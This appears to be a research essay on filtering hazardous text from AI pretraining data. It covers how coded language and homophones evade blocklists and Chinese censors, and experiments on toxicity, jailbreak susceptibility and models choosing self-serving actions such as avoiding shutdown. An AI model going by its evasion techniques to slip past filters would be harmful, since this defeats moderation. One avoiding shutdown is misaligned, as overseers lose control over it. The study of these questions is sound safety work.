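The numbers in this example are invented. A corpus contains 100,000 hazardous documents, 10 per cent of them written in coded language. The filter catches 98 per cent of the plain documents and 50 per cent of the coded ones.

| | Plain | Coded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Removed by the filter | 88,200 | 5,000 | 93,200 |
| Left in the corpus | 1,800 | 5,000 | 6,800 |

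The filter's true recall is 93.2 per cent. Coded text was a tenth of the hazardous text before filtering and is about 74 per cent of the hazardous text that remains. A developer who tests the filter only on plain examples will still report a recall of 98 per cent.

Improving the filter on plain text would help only a little. If recall on plain text rose to 99.9 per cent, the filter would miss only 90 plain documents, but the 5,000 coded ones would remain. The total number of documents left behind would fall by only a quarter, even though the reported recall would be almost perfect.

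The result depends heavily on the share of hazardous documents written in code. If it were 1 per cent instead of 10, the filter would leave 1,980 plain documents and 500 coded ones, true recall would be 97.5 per cent, and coded text would be a minor problem. Counting documents may also overstate the problem, because a coded post is often much shorter than a technical paper and gives the model less to learn from.

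### Why a keyword stage limits recall

When a blocklist chooses which documents a classifier will check, the filter can catch a hazardous document only if both stages flag it, so:

overall recall = recall of the blocklist × recall of the classifier on what the blocklist flags

If the blocklist flags 20 per cent of coded documents and the classifier recognises 95 per cent of those, the filter catches 19 per cent of coded documents. Even a perfect classifier would raise this only to 20 per cent.

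Search engines have the same limit when a fast first stage picks candidates for a slower model to rank. *Guiding Retrieval using LLM-based Listwise Rankers* (2025) calls it the "bounded recall problem". *LUCid* (2026), a study of how AI assistants search a user's past conversations, gives a short proof that the second stage can't return more of the relevant items than the first, because it chooses only from the first stage's results.

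The limit was high for the technical papers that *Deep Ignorance* targeted, but it is probably much lower for coded text.

### Why evaluations miss the problem

People who judge a search by its results can greatly overestimate the share of relevant documents it found. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied keyword searches of about 40,000 documents for two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit. Assistants ran and revised each search until the lawyers believed they had more than 75 per cent of the relevant documents. The researchers then sampled documents that the searches had not returned and had the lawyers judge them without knowing where they came from. On average, the searches had found at most 20 per cent of the relevant documents.

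Of the results the lawyers saw, 79 per cent were relevant, which gave them no hint of what was missing. Blair and Maron blame the assumption that a searcher can foresee the exact words that useful documents will contain. A developer who writes a blocklist makes the same assumption, even though some writers may deliberately choose words the developer won't foresee.

Keyword searches can bias the test set too. Hate speech is rare, so researchers often collect examples by searching for known hateful words. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) point out that a dataset built this way contains no hate expressed in other words. They built a broader one and tested three classifiers on it. The best found 65 of the 119 hateful tweets that contained a listed word, but only 4 of the 15 that did not. Fifteen tweets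 are too few for a precise estimate, and some may not have been in code, but datasets built by keyword search could not have revealed the problem.

The recall figures in *Deep Ignorance* have a similar flaw. *Deep Ignorance* added 1,027 hazardous web pages to its test set of papers and rewrites, and the blocklist's recall rose from 98.02 to 98.21 per cent. But the added pages all came from those the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them, and counting all 1,027 as caught gives exactly the reported increase. The test therefore provides no evidence about hazardous web pages that lack the listed terms.

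Sampling the text that a filter passes would solve part of this problem, but only if the people or models labelling the sample can recognise the code. Blair and Maron's lawyers could recognise a relevant document when they read it, but someone who doesn't know a code will label a coded advertisement harmless. In the resulting test, passing the advertisement counts as correct and catching it counts as a false alarm. A developer who tunes the classifier to do well on this test may train it to ignore the code.

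Random samples also take a lot of labelling because hate speech is rare. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 tweets from a single day, and on average only 0.7 per cent were hateful. The average precision of hate speech classifiers, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 87.2 per cent on specially written test sentences, 40 per cent on academic datasets and 9.4 per cent on the random tweets. Part of the drop comes from the rarity of hate, which lowers precision even if the classifier is no worse at recognising it. But recall was also poor. For most languages and countries, the 1 per cent of tweets that the best classifier scored highest contained only 20 to 40 per cent of the hateful tweets.

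An easier approach is to start with text whose meaning is known and disguise it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) reports that no large dataset of algospeak existed, so the researchers turned 20 sentences of Covid misinformation into 700 disguised versions. This avoids the labelling problem, but it can test only disguises that the researchers already know or can invent.

### Where the views part

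The disagreement over filtering comes down to four questions of fact:

1. Do writers evade filters at scale, or is most hazardous text still in plain words?
2. How fast do codes change, compared with how often developers update their filters?
3. Can filters recognise coded text at a cost that developers will pay for a whole corpus?
4. How much does a model learn about a hazard from the residue, once most of the plain text is gone?

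## The case that the answer depends on the kind of hazard

Some researchers expect that filtering will keep precise knowledge out of a model, but that even the best filter will not change how the model tends to behave. If they are right, coded text that gets past a filter matters mainly when it contains facts that the model could not learn from the rest of the corpus.

O'Brien and colleagues came to this view while trying to explain results that seemed to conflict. Their own models gained little knowledge of dangerous biology even during long adversarial fine-tuning. But two other teams, which had varied the amount of toxic or generally harmful text in pretraining, found that models trained on cleaner text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour.

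### What removing toxic text does

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues ran the first large experiment on this question in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered corpora. To find toxic documents, meaning profane, explicit, insulting or threatening ones, they used Perspective API, which was built to score online comments. Their strictest filter removed 39 per cent of the C4 corpus.

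The heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity in text written by people. The best detectors were trained on data from an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents. The strictest filter also lowered scores on general question answering by an average of 2.7 per cent, though the loss of so much training text may explain the drop.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about one billion parameters on a constant amount of clean text, some 20 billion tokens from C4, and varied how much toxic text they added. The toxic text came from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, and made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the data. The researchers then gave each model prompts, many of them hostile, about minority groups, and used Perspective API to score the continuations for toxicity from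 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity with no 4chan text | Toxicity with 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained on clean text. After every treatment in the table, it was less toxic. Steering made the largest difference. This method finds a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activations away from it during text generation. Strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering did little damage. The benefit peaked when 4chan text made up about 10 per cent of the training data.

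Li and colleagues think that a model which has read little toxic text stores the concept untidily, mixed up with unrelated ones. They measure this as entanglement. If each concept *i* has a direction *v*ᵢ of length 1 inside the model, its entanglement is the largest overlap with any other concept's direction:

entanglement of *i* = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

An entanglement value near 1 means that the developer can't suppress one concept without also changing another. In a tiny model built to test the idea, the entanglement of a rare pattern dropped sharply as the team added more examples of it. In the language models, simple classifiers applied to the internal activations detected toxicity slightly better after the models were trained on 4chan data.

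This argument for keeping toxic text is weaker when the model's weights are published. Anyone who has the weights can turn off the steering and leave out the polite prompt, and would then have the more toxic of the two models. The finding is more useful to a company that controls how its model runs.

### Safe text alone did not make a safer model

The second team, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), looked at harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, they scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of those pages. After ordinary safety training, all the models resisted nearly every attack. Differences between them appeared only after the team fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which undid much of the safety training.

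After that step, a model pretrained on unfiltered pages complied with 38.8 per cent of harmful requests. Filtering made this slightly worse, as a model pretrained only on pages with a score of 0 complied with 43.8 per cent.

Adding text worked better. When the team rewrote the mildly unsafe pages to explain the risks and put them back, compliance fell to 33.6 per cent. In one of these pages, a caption for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Invented dialogues in which someone declines a harmful request brought compliance down to 25.1 per cent, and educational articles on why such requests are harmful brought it to 20.0 per cent.

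Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. But the experiment doesn't isolate that cause very well. A filter that keeps only pages with a score of 0 removes much more than abuse, including a lot of sober writing about violence and prejudice, and the rise was only five points.

O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on two of these models, one filtered and one not. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests, and also gave them few-shot prompts, which show a model several such examples before the real request. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, but it was considerably more vulnerable to few-shot prompts. Circuit breaking, which fine-tuning had quickly undone in the biology experiments, protected these models well. The team warns that results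 from models this small may not hold for large ones.

### Few documents or many

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small part of the corpus, which a filter can remove. A propensity, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, doesn't require precise knowledge. A model could presumably pick it up from novels, arguments, court reports and jokes, and no filter could remove all of those and leave a useful corpus.

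Some older results fit this explanation. Longpre and colleagues found that books were the most toxic part of the Pile, another well-known corpus, and also among its best-written parts. Removing the books, which made up 6.9 per cent of the data, reduced toxic output by 6.2 per cent, a larger drop than from removing a collection of web pages almost four times the size. Most of that drop came from a measure with a wide margin of error, so the exact figure is unreliable. In the 4chan experiment, the model trained only on cleaned web pages still scored 41.4 for toxicity.

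But filtering can shift a propensity. *Alignment Pretraining* used a blocklist to remove most writing about AI from the pretraining data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model then had to choose, as an AI assistant, between a responsible action and a self-serving one, such as avoiding shutdown. Filtering reduced the share of self-serving choices from 45 to 31 per cent on one set of questions and from 40 to 22 per cent on another. This propensity may have been easier to filter than toxicity because much of the text behind it is about one subject with its own vocabulary.

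Even here, adding text did more than removing it. When the team left the corpus unfiltered and added invented stories of AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1 per cent of the data, self-serving choices fell to 9 per cent on the first set. Filtering as well made little further difference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is more optimistic than O'Brien and colleagues, and describes work on pretraining data as a strong safeguard against both harmful capabilities and harmful propensities. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the *Consensus* covers all changes to the data, including additions.

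*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that filtering out knowledge of whole fields of science or engineering seems to build more durable safeguards than filtering out niche topics. This is a second difficulty for the idea that filtering works simply because the relevant documents are few, since it should then work best on the narrowest subjects. Perhaps a model that knows the rest of a field can fill a small gap or quickly relearn what is missing.

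Official summaries distinguish between kinds of hazard in different ways. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) contrasts complex behaviour, such as helping to develop a weapon, with simpler things, such as writing offensive text. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Either distinction separates virology from insults. But a short recipe for something dangerous is precise knowledge that is neither broad nor especially complex, and it is largely unclear from the evidence whether filtering would keep it out of a model for long.

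How well filtering works may depend more on how much information an attacker has to put back than on the number of source documents. An attacker can show a model an abusive tone in a few lines, but has to supply the papers to give it a virologist's knowledge. This difference would explain why few-shot prompts worked so well on the filtered model from *Safety Pretraining*. It also fits the biology experiments, where the filtered models needed the relevant abstract for each question.

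The tests also differ. The biology test measures whether a model knows the answer, whereas Maini and colleagues count how often a model complies with a request. A model that knows nothing about explosives can still agree to help build a bomb, so their measure would barely detect a lack of knowledge. Some of the contrast between knowledge and propensity may therefore come from what each team chose to measure.

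### Refusing an unfamiliar subject

Rathi and Radford's medical experiment bears on whether a model has to know about a hazard to refuse questions about it. Their token-filtered model learned to refuse health questions more reliably than a model trained on all the medical text. This seems to contradict the findings on toxicity, where more exposure to toxic text made models easier to control.

Their explanation is that the two tasks differ. A model trained without medical text can identify a medical question by the words it was never trained to predict, without understanding them. Toxic text has no such signal, because most of the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences.

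Rathi and Radford checked this by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The classifiers separated medical from other text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. But they were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models, which suggests that these models' activations marked medicine as unfamiliar but held little other information about it. A developer could teach such a model to refuse the whole subject but probably not to follow different rules for different parts of it.

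The advantage appeared only with token removal, which hides the medical words completely. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model.

If the explanation is right, the method should work poorly on codes made from ordinary words. Pretraining data includes "pot" in thousands of recipes and "accountant" in plenty of tax advice, so neither word would be unfamiliar to a model in a request about drugs or sex work. A respelling such as "w33d" might be unfamiliar if the filter had removed most examples of it. This is an inference from the medical results, and testing it would require coded requests.

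### Which hazards people write about in code

How much coded language a text uses depends largely on who has to understand it. Scientists want strangers to follow them, while a dealer needs only buyers who know the slang. The table applies this reasoning to five hazards. Its entries are judgements supported by scattered examples, not measurements.

| Hazard | How much is in code | Where most of the harm lies |
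|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology | Little | Facts |
| Drug trade | Much of it, where moderators are watching | Contact between buyer and seller, with facts in some discussions of manufacture |
| Hate | Some | Attitude |
| Self-harm | Much of it on moderated platforms | Attitude, with some facts about methods |
| Fraud | Little in messages to victims, more among fraudsters | Contact with the victim, with facts about techniques |

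Drug sellers have a reason to use code, but they don't always do so. Stranisci and colleagues, for example, found an advertisement for cannabis sweets that was not in code. Whether or not an advertisement is coded, a model trained on it can't put users in touch with the seller years later, so a developer's failure to filter it out matters much less than a failure to filter out a laboratory protocol.

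A thread that moves from buying a drug to making it is more worrying. If the writers use slang for the drug and everyday names for the ingredients, a blocklist might catch very little of the thread.

Hate is different because so much of it is written in plain language. Most of the hateful tweets that Rahman and colleagues used as a test contained a listed word. Even if a filter caught every dog whistle in a corpus, a model could still learn contempt from openly abusive posts that the filter missed and from quotations in books and news reports. Coded language is therefore probably not the main reason why filtering fails to remove hateful attitudes. Coded posts add knowledge of the code, which a model can use to write abuse that moderators overlook.

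Writing about self-harm combines several of these problems. Posts that encourage it may use the same coded language as posts from support groups, and some of the dangerous facts also appear in plain medical writing, which most developers would want to keep.

Scam letters can't rely on private slang because victims have to understand them, though a fraudster may respell a few words to get past a spam filter. But removing scam letters would probably do little, because a model can learn to write a persuasive letter from honest ones. Fraudsters have more reason to use jargon when they exchange techniques with each other, and those exchanges contain more facts than the letters do.

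Experts had similar doubts before most of these experiments. In a survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), several saw promise in removing specialised data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They disagreed about most other risks, partly because it is hard to say which text about elections, for example, is high-risk. Several expected data curation to reduce bias and discrimination, but this fits poorly with the later findings on toxicity.

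On this reasoning, coded language weakens filtering most when the harm comes from facts that writers have a motive to hide, as in drug manufacture or techniques of fraud. Rare knowledge is easier to filter, but each missed document matters more. If only ten documents in a corpus describe a method and three are in code, a filter that catches all the plain ones still leaves 30 per cent of what people wrote about it.

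### Whether a model needs to have read coded abuse

Some developers may want coded text in the corpus. A model trained without the word "unalive" could misunderstand a distressed teenager who uses it, and one that can't recognize a dog whistle may repeat it in a speech or a translation. Longpre et al. and Li et al. both found that models detect toxicity better when trained on more of it, which supports this concern, though neither experiment separated coded abuse from plain abuse.

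Developers could filter such text out of the pretraining data and teach it to the model later, with labels that explain what it means. Existing experiments test only parts of this proposal.

In one test, Maini and colleagues inserted a warning tag throughout unsafe passages during pretraining. When the finished model wrote, a search procedure could then discard the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. Harmful requests succeeded about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent when the tags appeared only in fine-tuning.

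The model with late tags had already been trained on unfiltered web pages during pretraining, so the result is weaker evidence against teaching such text later than it seems. It shows that late labels did not undo what the model had learned from those pages, but not how a model would respond if the harmful text had labels from the start. The figure for early tags also matches the result for the team's full recipe, which included the rewritten pages and the refusals, so timing may account for only part of the gap.

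Longpre and colleagues came closer to a real test. They fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of abuse before measuring how well it detected further examples, and the models pretrained on heavily filtered data still did worse. Fine-tuning therefore did not fully replace what the models would have learned from the removed text, at least for models of that size and the ordinary abuse in those datasets.

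"Later" could also mean the last part of pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding stories of well-behaved AI systems only during the final 10 per cent of training gave most of the benefit of adding them throughout. A developer might likewise filter the rest of the corpus and add coded posts, each with an explanation, near the end. Starting late would leave time to include codes that outsiders had only recently worked out. Somebody would still have to find and explain those codes, and both the filter and the explained posts would miss any that nobody outside the group had noticed.

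A company that keeps its weights private could instead train a separate detector on coded abuse and keep that text away from the main model.

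## What Chinese internet censorship shows about evading filters

Chinese internet users have been wording posts to evade filters for well over a decade, and researchers have measured what the users do and how the censors respond. The censors use some of the same tools as AI developers, including lists of banned words. They also employ people to read posts, and they can punish the writers.

### How platforms censor

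The Chinese government leaves most of the censorship to companies. As Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues explain in *Every Rose Has Its Thorn* (2015), a platform is liable for what its users post, and the authorities can fine it or revoke its licence. In 2014 they fined Sina, the company behind the microblogging site Weibo, 5.1 million yuan over prohibited content. The rules forbid things like "disrupting social order and stability" without defining them, so companies tend to delete too much.

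Each company keeps its own list of banned words. Knockel and colleagues reverse-engineered four live video apps and recovered 17,547 different keywords. This was possible because the apps check messages on the user's device, so they have to store the list there. The largest app, YY, replaced words on one list with asterisks and silently discarded messages containing words on another. If a message contained a word from either list, the app also sent the company a copy of it.

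WeChat, China's main messaging app, checks messages on its own servers, so outsiders can only send test messages and see which fail to arrive. Tests by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, show that WeChat often blocks combinations of words (*Censored Contagion*, 2020). A message disappears only if it contains every word in the combination, though the words can be far apart. The two-term rule in *Deep Ignorance* is a looser version of this.

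Companies also employ human censors. One that runs two video platforms employed 74 people to monitor content, and another claimed to have more than 100. On Weibo, software can hold a post for human review before it appears, and censors can delete it afterwards. *The Velocity of Censorship*, a 2013 study that Knockel and colleagues summarise, found that Weibo deleted posts within minutes. Censors particularly target posts about the army's killing of protesters in Beijing on 4 June 1989, and Global Voices (2019) reported that many of these disappeared within half an hour.

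### Why Chinese suits homophones

Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015), in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, counted 12,166 characters in a large sample of Weibo posts but only 419 sounds, ignoring tone. Each sound therefore has about 29 characters on average, which gives a writer plenty of substitutes for a banned word.

The government justified censorship as a way to build a "harmonious" society, so users began to say that a deleted post had been "harmonised". The word for "harmonious", *hexie*, differs only in tone from the word for "river crab", so users began to write about river crabs instead. They also wrote about the "grass mud horse", *cao ni ma*, which sounds like an obscene insult about somebody's mother, and pretended that it was a kind of alpaca.

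Writers can disguise a date without using a pun. "May 35th" means 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, if you keep counting days past 31 May. China Digital Times, a news site that tracks Chinese censorship, has collected banned terms about the crackdown, and about a third of them refer to the date.

Public figures get coded names in the same way. Michigan Public's *Don't get 'river-crabbed!' How China is cracking down on punny dissent* (2024) describes a blogger who asked how to clean a flask, because a Chinese word for "flask" sounds like the name of the president, Xi Jinping. Researchers call such names morphs. According to two studies that Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues review, software can match common morphs to the people they stand for if it can learn from both censored and uncensored text. Names invented by people were funnier and more apt than names invented by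 a computer, but they were also easier for software to decode, because a good joke has to include a clue to the person's identity.

### An experiment with 608 censored posts

Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues wanted to know whether homophones could get past censors if a computer produced them in large numbers. They chose 608 posts that Weibo had censored and wrote software to replace the words that had probably led to the censorship with homophones. The software used common characters and varied its choices, so that censors could not block the homophones by adding one substitute to their list.

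The team then used 12 new accounts to post both versions of every message and watched the posts for 48 hours. Weibo blocked or froze half of the accounts during the experiment.

| What happened | Original wording | Homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Published | 552 | 576 |
| Removed individually | 31 | 177 |
| Lost with the account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

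Posts with homophones were slightly more likely to appear at all. Among the posts that Weibo removed individually, those with homophones lasted 3.94 hours on average and the originals lasted 1.3 hours, which is the basis for the paper's finding that homophones made posts last three times as long. But this comparison excludes all posts that disappeared along with their accounts, so it includes only 31 originals. Survival times also varied widely, and a few long-lived posts may explain much of the difference. After two days, about the same share of each version was still online.

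More than half of the undisguised posts also survived, even though Weibo had censored the same words before. The researchers suggest that the censors paid less attention to new accounts without followers and to old news. Weibo did remove a larger share of the more recent posts.

To test whether people could understand the disguised posts, the team had three native speakers, hired online, read each one. Readers reported difficulty in only 2.85 per cent of the 1,824 readings. However, they knew that some words had been replaced, and they judged their own understanding. When the team asked for the original words, readers recovered all of them in about 30 per cent of cases and at least half in about 60 per cent.

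The gist of a complaint about an official is probably all that its writer wanted to convey, but someone following a chemical procedure needs the exact words. If coded instructions are as hard to reconstruct as these posts were, code would be much better at protecting political speech than at transmitting hazardous knowledge. This is an inference, and it may not hold for a community's established code, which its members would find easier to read than the random substitutes used here.

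### What it would cost to block every homophone

Censors could ban all the likely homophones of a word, but they would also catch innocent posts that happened to contain the same characters. In a sample of 11.7 million public posts, Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues found an average of 5,510 accidental matches for each banned word. Weibo carried about 100 million posts a day, so the number for the whole site would be:

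5,510 × (100 million ÷ 11.7 million) ≈ 47,000 posts a day for each banned word

One person reading 50 posts a minute would need more than 15 hours to read them. For all 422 banned words in the study, the total would be nearly 20 million posts a day, or a fifth of the site's daily posts. The true share would be lower because that total counts a post twice if it matches two words.

A social media company that deleted a fifth of its users' posts would drive many users away. An AI developer has more freedom, because people don't see their harmless documents disappear from a training corpus. Deleting a fifth of all Chinese text would still be a bigger loss than the tenth that O'Brien and colleagues discarded with little harm, particularly since the developer would have to repeat the deletion for every other hazard. The developer could instead run a classifier on the matching documents and delete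 only those it flags. This would replace the 15 hours of human reading with a modest amount of computing, provided that the classifier could tell a coded post from an innocent one.

### What the censors' own lists contain

Once a substitute becomes popular, censors can add it to a list, and the recovered lists show that they did so for years. Citizen Lab's *Censoring a Commemoration* (2013) gives 71 search terms that Weibo blocked around the anniversary of 4 June. In one of them, the "six" of the date is in Latin letters and the "four" is a Chinese character. A year later, Weibo was also blocking the date in Roman numerals, according to the BBC's *10 words blocked on Weibo for Tiananmen anniversary*.

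*Censored Commemoration* (2019) reports that by 2019, 3,132 of the 16,254 censored keywords on the app YY referred to 4 June, the largest collection on the subject that Citizen Lab has found. YY added 306 more between January and May of that year, including a phrase added on 29 May that wrote 4 June as "VIIV".

The same thing happened early in the Covid pandemic. WeChat blocked messages that combined certain words with a phrase that means "virus of officialdom" and sounds like the Chinese for "coronavirus". It also blocked messages that contained both "himself" and "someone", which had become a code for Xi. Citizen Lab found 516 blocked combinations related to the disease in the first six weeks of 2020.

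Companies differ greatly in how closely they follow events. Between February and May 2015, YY changed its stricter list 21 times, while another app, GuaGua, never downloaded an update, according to Lantern, an online collection of findings from censorship research. Companies also ban different words. Ng (2013), in *根据相关法律法规和政策,部分搜索结果未予显示*, took 3,311 terms from the lists of two chat programs and found that Weibo's search blocked only 16.1 per cent of them, and 14.5 per cent three weeks later.

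A code that one company's censors know well can still work on another company's platform. Weibo was blocking Roman numerals in 2014, and five years later YY was still adding a version of them to its blocklist, although it may already have blocked other versions.

These lists would help an AI developer more than they helped the censors, because a developer can combine lists from many companies and apply them to old posts. Citizen Lab has published its keyword data. But a developer would need to check the combined list before using it, because some of the keywords also appear in harmless posts. YY's additions in 2019, for example, included "marathon team" and "Victoria Park", where people in Hong Kong held an annual vigil.

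Censors run into this problem too. On 31 December 2019, YY banned 45 terms related to the new disease in Wuhan. Six weeks later it dropped five of them, including "pneumonia patient" and "virus infected". The five were shorter on average than the rest, and Citizen Lab suspects they had been blocking too many ordinary conversations.

### One interview in 22 formats

On 10 March 2020, Xi visited Wuhan. The Chinese magazine *Ren Wu* had just published an interview with Ai Fen, the head of emergency medicine at a Wuhan hospital, who said her superiors had reprimanded her for warning colleagues about the coronavirus. People shared the article quickly that day, and the authorities deleted it just as quickly (Hong Kong Free Press, 2020). The original disappeared from the magazine's WeChat account within hours, according to Quartz.

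Readers responded by reposting the article in disguise. In a report carried by VOA, Reuters counted at least five languages and 22 formats, including Braille, Morse code, emojis, sheet music, text written backwards, and Elvish from *The Lord of the Rings*. One user told Coda Story they had translated the article into the characters found on ancient bronzes and oracle bones. That version drew more than 40,000 views in an hour before censors took it down.

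The views show how widely a disguised text can spread before a censor catches it, but not how many people could read it. Hardly anyone reads oracle bone script or Morse code fluently. Most people who shared these versions presumably already knew what the article said or could find a plainer copy. King-wa Fu, who studies Chinese media at the University of Hong Kong, told Coda Story that the disguises kept the article online longer, but that people were mainly protesting and would not necessarily mind if the censors eventually succeeded.

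Plain copies matter more than disguised ones in a training corpus. The interview survived in ordinary Chinese and in translation on websites outside China, where a developer's web crawler could find it. A developer who wanted to keep a model from learning its contents would have to remove all of these copies as well as the disguised ones. If a few plain copies stayed in the corpus with the Morse code and emoji versions, a model might learn to match the disguised text to the plain text, though nobody appears to have tested this with the interview.

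### The campaign against disguise itself

Chinese authorities have also tried to discourage coded writing in general, rather than ban codes one by one. In July 2022, Weibo promised to crack down on homophones and deliberate misspellings to stop "harmful information", according to *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. In October 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Education announced a campaign against online writing that distorts the sound, form or meaning of words, invents jargon or overuses obscure expressions. The notice, which Language Log reproduces in *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation*, gives protecting children as a main reason and concentrates on prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending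 topics.

Many users replied that the censors had created the problem. "There are too many 'sensitive words,' so we use homophones instead," one wrote, in a comment translated by China Digital Times. Within three days, Weibo began filtering the comments under the post that announced the campaign, and many disappeared.

The regulator has kept adding restrictions, though the later ones have broader targets. In September 2025 it began a two-month campaign against content that stirs up hostility or spreads pessimism (Global Voices, *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online*, 2025). New rules for people who publish on several platforms took effect on 1 September 2026. They ban 11 activities and are meant to curb rumours and online bullying, according to Zheng's *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies*.

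The 2024 campaign does not seem to have ended coded writing, which by then had spread far beyond politics. In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) examined the captions of 200,913 film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels, most of which also publish on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. About 80 per cent of the channels replaced Chinese characters with Latin letters in some words, mostly those about killing, death, the police or weapons. Creators also disguised "first" and "most", apparently because Chinese advertising law restricts superlatives.

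Yet the creators usually wrote these words normally. They disguised words about killing in 5.5 per cent of appearances, and words about poison and drugs in 4.3 per cent. Across all the subjects that Zhao counted, the share was about 2.7 per cent. He did not count homophones or emojis, so the real share is higher, but the captions still contain far more plain text than code. A filter that missed every disguised word would often recognise the subject of a video from the words around it.

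The writers may also have disguised words unnecessarily. Zhao restored the original wording in a sample of captions and ran them through two commercial tools that creators use to check for sensitive terms. The tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words that the creators had disguised. Film summaries are a poor guide to how people write about banned politics, where the proportion of coded text is probably much higher. But they do show that almost all writers can use coded words while leaving most of their text plain.

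### Whether a little friction is enough

Censorship can work without deleting every reference to a subject. Decades after 1989, Chinese internet users still use codes to mention 4 June. But if a post disappears after four hours, or can be understood only by people who already know the code, most of the public never learns what it says.

The phrase "May 35th" reminds people of the killings if they already know about them, but tells everyone else almost nothing. The journalist Louisa Lim showed 100 students in Beijing the photograph of a man standing in front of a column of tanks, and only 15 recognised it, according to GBH (2017), an American broadcaster. Internet filters only partly explain this, because Chinese history textbooks also omit the event and people have reason to fear discussing it. Analysts told The Washington Post that heavy censorship can even attract attention to what it hides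 (*Despite censorship, young Chinese are learning the truth about Tiananmen Square*). Still, the students' ignorance suggests that a population can lose a piece of knowledge while codes for it still circulate.

Evidence from Chinese internet censorship somewhat supports the idea that filtering works despite imperfect labels, because readers often need knowledge from elsewhere to understand a code.

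The comparison has limits. People give up when a text is tedious to decode, but a model trains on every document in its corpus. Fast deletion also protects a corpus less than it protects the public. A crawler may copy a post before the censors reach it, and sites such as China Digital Times preserve deleted posts, sometimes with an explanation of the code. A developer who wanted the same result as the censors would have to filter those archives too.

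### Censorship as an accidental training filter

When developers collect Chinese web pages, they get text that has already been censored. Platforms have removed much of the plain writing about banned subjects, but some of the coded writing has survived. Training on these pages resembles the missing experiment on coded language and pretraining, except that the training corpora also include uncensored text from outside China.

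In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt tested whether the censored text affects models' output. They searched Common Crawl for pages from 326 websites that follow Chinese censorship rules, including state media, and found material from 325 of them. They tested seven existing American models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, between November 2024 and January 2025, but did not train any themselves.

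Chinese has two sets of characters. People in mainland China mostly write in Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong, where speech online has been freer, mostly use Traditional ones. The researchers used both to ask the same questions, which avoided the differences in meaning that translation introduces. If censored text had influenced a model, its answers in Simplified characters should lean further towards what the Chinese government permits.

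Each question was "Tell me about" followed by a subject. The 1,147 sensitive subjects came from censors' keyword lists, a database of political prisoners and the team's own selection. For comparison, the team also asked about 491 random nouns with no political meaning. It asked each model every question ten times. It also asked in English for answers in one script or the other.

The team compared the answers in four ways:

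- It counted how often the models refused.
- It measured how opinionated the answers were, by adding their scores for positive and negative sentiment.
- It trained a classifier to distinguish articles in Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, from articles in the Chinese Wikipedia. The classifier correctly identified 91 per cent of news articles from state media and the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, and the team then applied it to the models' answers.
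- It measured how closely the answers associated each subject with words of praise or criticism.

Every model showed a significant difference on at least some of these measures. When the questions were in Chinese, four of the seven models gave significantly less opinionated answers in Simplified characters. The classifier also rated the Simplified answers as significantly more like censored text for four models, though not the same four. In one pair of ChatGPT answers about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, the Simplified version mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, while the Traditional version described camps, surveillance and genocide.

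The evidence is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. Ahmed and colleagues count any difference in refusals as possible evidence of censorship, but most models refused more often in Traditional characters. For the two Claude models, the classifier flagged almost no answers in Simplified characters as censored but a substantial number in Traditional ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

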